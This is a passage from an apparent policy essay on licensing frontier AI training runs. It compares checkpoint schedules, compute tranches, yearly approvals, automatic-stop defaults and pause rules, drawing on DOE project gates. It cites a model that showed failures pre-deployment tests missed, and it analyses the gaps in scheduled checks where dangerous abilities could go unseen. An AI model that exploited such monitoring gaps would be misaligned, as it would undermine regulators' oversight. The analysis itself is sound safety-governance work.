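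The timing of the checks makes the delay harder to justify. At the first check, the model has used less compute than GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2×10^25 FLOP. At the last, it has used half as much as Grok 4. Better algorithms would make these checkpoints more capable than the comparison suggests, but evaluators would probably still learn little from the first two. After the last check, the developer uses three-quarters of its compute, when the model is most likely to go beyond what anyone has tested.

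If a dangerous ability were equally likely to appear on any day of training, an average of 27 days would pass before the next check, counting the tests at the end of the run as a check. Checking at each doubling of compute would help only a little. The six checks, from 1/64 to 1/2 of the run's total compute, would require 84 days of reviews and still leave the last 45 days of training unchecked.

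### Better schedules

Evenly spaced checks at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the run would fall on days 22.5, 45 and 67.5, and would cut the average wait for the next check from 27 days to about 11. The reviews would still add 42 days if training stopped for them.

Training could instead continue during the reviews, but this works badly with the fourfold schedule. By the time evaluators finish their first review, on day 15.4, the run has passed the second check and used 11 times as much compute as it had at the checkpoint they examined. With even spacing, compute grows by a factor of at most about 1.6 during a review, and each result arrives before the next check.

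The regulator could also limit this growth. In the version below, the developer may continue until it has used 1.5 times the compute of the checkpoint under review, and must then wait for the result. At the first check, it reaches the limit after 11.25 days and waits 2.75 days. It doesn't have to wait at the other two checks.

Another approach is to move some of the testing to smaller models. Before the main run, the developer uses the same methods to train two complete models, one with 1/64 of the planned compute and one with 1/16. Together these models need about 8 percent of the main run's compute, or seven days of the cluster's time, although a developer would probably train similar models anyway to forecast the loss. Evaluators can test the two models while builders finish the cluster.

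| Schedule | Longest stretch of training between checks | Days added by reviews | Largest growth in compute before a result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fourfold checks, training stops | 67.5 days | 42 | None |
| Fourfold checks, training continues | 67.5 days | 0 | 11 times |
| Even checks, training stops | 22.5 days | 42 | None |
| Even checks, training continues | 22.5 days | 0 | 1.6 times |
| Even checks, training continues to the 1.5 limit | 22.5 days | 2.75 | 1.5 times |
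| Two smaller models first, then one check at 1/4, training stops | 67.5 days | 14 | None |

Smaller models have an advantage over early checkpoints because the developer can finish them, so evaluators see what the whole method produces, including post-training. But the larger of the two has only a sixteenth of the main model's compute, so testing it can't rule out abilities that appear later. The best combination is probably to test both smaller models before the baseline gate and then use evenly spaced checks with the 1.5 limit. The whole run would take just under 93 days.

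That schedule still needs two adjustments. The switch from pretraining to reinforcement learning may change the model's behaviour more than another few weeks of pretraining would, so the regulator should add a check at the switch, wherever it falls in the schedule. Evaluators should also give a copy of each checkpoint some quick post-training before they test it.

Computing power for the tests shouldn't be a problem. If the developer set aside 1 percent of its budget, or 10^25 FLOP, a model with 2 trillion weights could generate about 2.5 trillion tokens for the evaluators. Skilled people are harder to find. Using the same evaluators at every check would help, and the Department of Energy similarly asks for peer reviewers who already know the project. The outside assessors now embedded at OpenAI could also save set-up time this way. If that cut each review to seven days, even a schedule that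 stopped training three times would add only 21 days, or 23 percent.

### A run, a tranche or a year's programme

In the process described so far, the developer receives a single budget for the run in parts. The regulator could instead approve the run once and not intervene until it ends, or approve all of the developer's plans for a year.

Approving each run is closest to an ordinary DOE project, which normally has a single construction gate. This approach gives the developer certainty and the regulator one clear decision. Its weakness is that the regulator must decide before the main model exists.

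Approving compute in tranches loosely resembles DOE's phasing, in which each subproject has its own baseline. Under the Order, CD-2 is "never split", meaning that a subproject can't have half a baseline. A training regulator should apply that rule to the whole run. If each tranche had its own capability limits, the developer could ask for slightly higher ones every time, and nobody would ever approve or refuse the final model. It is safer to fix the limits for the whole run at CD-2 and release only the compute in parts.

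A yearly approval has a precedent in DOE's portfolios, in which a group of projects can share a single Critical Decision or a single buying strategy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several company-wide rules that could form the content of such an approval:

- The company spends at least 70 percent of its compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable.
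- The company uses only models that finished training at least nine months ago to help with its AI research.
- Outside assessors with the same access as employees estimate the company's risk for a coming period, and the company has to stay below a maximum.

These rules apply to the small experiments and internal uses that a gate on one large run would miss. The compute shares are also hard to use against one company, because they apply equally to all. But the AI Futures Project thinks a fixed share would slow progress too much at first and too little later, when the danger is greater. It prefers the risk limit in principle, but warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could abuse the assessors' judgements.

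The group's example of a risk limit is a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month for each company. If a company used its full allowance every month, the chance over a year would be:

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11 percent

The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk by the standards of aviation, but argues that companies might otherwise take even greater risks. However, a regulator that licensed runs on this basis would have to defend an 11 percent chance of catastrophe in public, and it is hard to imagine one doing so.

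A year is also a long time for one approval to cover. If training compute grows fivefold over the year and better algorithms add a factor of 2.8, a developer on trend would be using about 14 times as much effective compute at the end as at the beginning, so evidence about the models it trained in January would be of little use in judging those it trains in December.

### Four ways for a run to go wrong

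The table compares the three units of approval on four failures, assuming that the tranches have even checks and that the yearly programme has outside assessors with continuous access.

| Failure | Approval of each run | Approval of each tranche | Approval of a year's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous before release | Missed until the use gate | Found at a check, if the tests are good enough | Found if assessors watch experiments and internal use |
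| A surprise appears late in training | Missed until the run ends | Up to 22.5 days to the next check | Depends on how closely assessors watch that run |
| The developer splits its run | Each part may look too small to need approval | No gain, if the regulator adds up the compute | No gain within the year |
| The reviewer is late | One long wait before training | Several possible short waits | The whole company waits, or continues on old evidence |

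A model might be dangerous before release, and scheduled tests might not find the danger, whichever unit the regulator approves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

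In the illustrative design, the same model could have passed all three checks during training. The regulator would then depend on the two-step gate at the end, which starts with a small group and lets officials withdraw permission. A yearly programme handles this better because its assessors are already inside the company when staff start using the model. Even a small group can give a dangerous model access to something important, so the first permission should allow only closely monitored work.

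Suppose the model becomes much better at cyberattacks late in training, on day 70. The evaluators are still examining the checkpoint from day 67.5, and training won't stop for them because the 1.5 limit is above the total budget. Scheduled checks alone would not detect the change until the run ended.

The developer should therefore run quick automated tests on a new checkpoint every day and stop training immediately if a score crosses a hard limit. These tests would be cruder than a full review and would sometimes stop a harmless run. Evaluators could then take a few days to check whether the result was real.

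*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would tie the gates to capabilities instead of compute. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold, beginning with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a version of the loss. It hasn't specified the threshold or how a developer would pass. Developers would still need the daily tests and the scheduled checks to know when a model had reached a threshold.

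The discovery may also matter to other developers, who could be using similar methods. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a developer's model fails its tests, the developer pauses some of its work, and other developers are notified and pause related work. They resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. A regulator could pass on the warning without revealing the first company's methods. It should probably require extra tests from the others before making them stop, because otherwise one false alarm could halt the whole industry.

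Suppose the developer splits the work into four successive runs of 2.5×10^26 FLOP. If the regulator adds up the compute across the runs, each one ends exactly where a check or the final gate would have been in a single run, so the developer gains nothing by splitting.

A yearly limit removes the reason to split a run within the year, but not across two years. The developer could start in November, use the rest of that year's allowance, and continue in January with the next year's. The regulator could prevent this by counting compute over the previous 12 months instead of the calendar year.

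With the 1.5 limit, a late review would idle the cluster longest at the first check. If a review took 24 days instead of 14, the cluster would be idle for 12.75 days at the first check, 1.5 days at the second, and not at all at the third, where the unfinished review would carry over to the use gate. The regulator should therefore give its best-prepared team the first check.

No single unit handles all four failures well. A sensible division would be to approve the developer's security, monitoring and staffing once a year, approve each run's baseline once, and then release the compute in tranches. The yearly approval would shorten the other reviews because evaluators wouldn't need to examine the same security system for every run. It shouldn't replace the baseline approval, since it contains no evidence about the particular model.

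### What happens when a deadline passes

The Department of Energy (DOE) has review deadlines, but a project isn't approved just because a deadline passes. If issues remain open 15 days after an Advisory Board meeting, the central project office sends them to the Deputy Secretary for a final decision. DOE sets no deadline for that decision. The open-ended wait is tolerable for a building, but it could leave a training cluster idle for weeks.

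Automatic approval would solve that problem but create a worse one, because an understaffed regulator would let dangerous runs through by falling behind. A developer could make this more likely by submitting thousands of pages shortly before the deadline. Automatic refusal would be safer, but it would give the regulator little reason to hurry and would be harder to defend in court if judges treated the licence as a restriction on speech.

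The default should depend on what could go wrong while everyone waits:

| Decision | Default if the reviewer is late |
|---|---|
| Notice of a planned run | Planning continues |
| Reserving hardware | Approved, if the chips have another permitted use |
| Run baseline | No approval; the head of the regulator must decide within five days |
| Start of training | No approval; the head of the regulator must decide within five days |
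| Check during training | Training continues to the 1.5 limit, then stops |
| Internal use or release | No approval; the previous model stays in service |
| Yearly approval | Last year's limits continue, but no new frontier run starts |

The review clock would start once the developer had supplied all the required evidence and stop if the developer changed the plan. If the head of the regulator also missed the deadline, the developer could ask a court to order a decision but not to approve the run. The regulator would refund the review fee and extend the developer's approvals by any time lost. DOE makes a similar distinction between changes imposed from outside the department and a project's own failures.

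The rule for yearly approvals follows what usually happens when Congress is late with the federal budget. A temporary law keeps agencies running at roughly last year's level, and new projects generally have to wait. The Department of Energy tells its projects to plan for this. Under the same rule, an AI developer whose approval was late could keep serving customers and continue existing runs, but could not start its next model. The developer would complain loudly, which would give the regulator a strong incentive to finish.

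Alerts during training need a stricter default, because something may be going wrong at that moment. Under the OpenAI guidelines that 卜 describes, a training job pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The stop system in OpenAI's *Control Room* also halts models if the system itself fails. A false alarm might delay training by an hour, so stopping first and investigating afterwards is an easy choice.

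A pause also needs a way to end. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that OpenAI hadn't said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume. A company can leave its own plans open, but a regulator that stops another organization's run should state within a few days what evidence would allow a restart. The regulator should then conduct a 10-day review of the new evidence and keep the run stopped until it decides.

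If the answer is still no, the developer has a partly trained model, possibly a dangerous one. When DOE cancels a project after CD-2, it has to record the reasons, the money spent and the effect on the need the project was meant to meet. A refusal to continue training should also specify whether the developer may use the weights for safety research, must keep them in more secure storage or must delete them. Otherwise, the developer could stop training as ordered and still use the last checkpoint.
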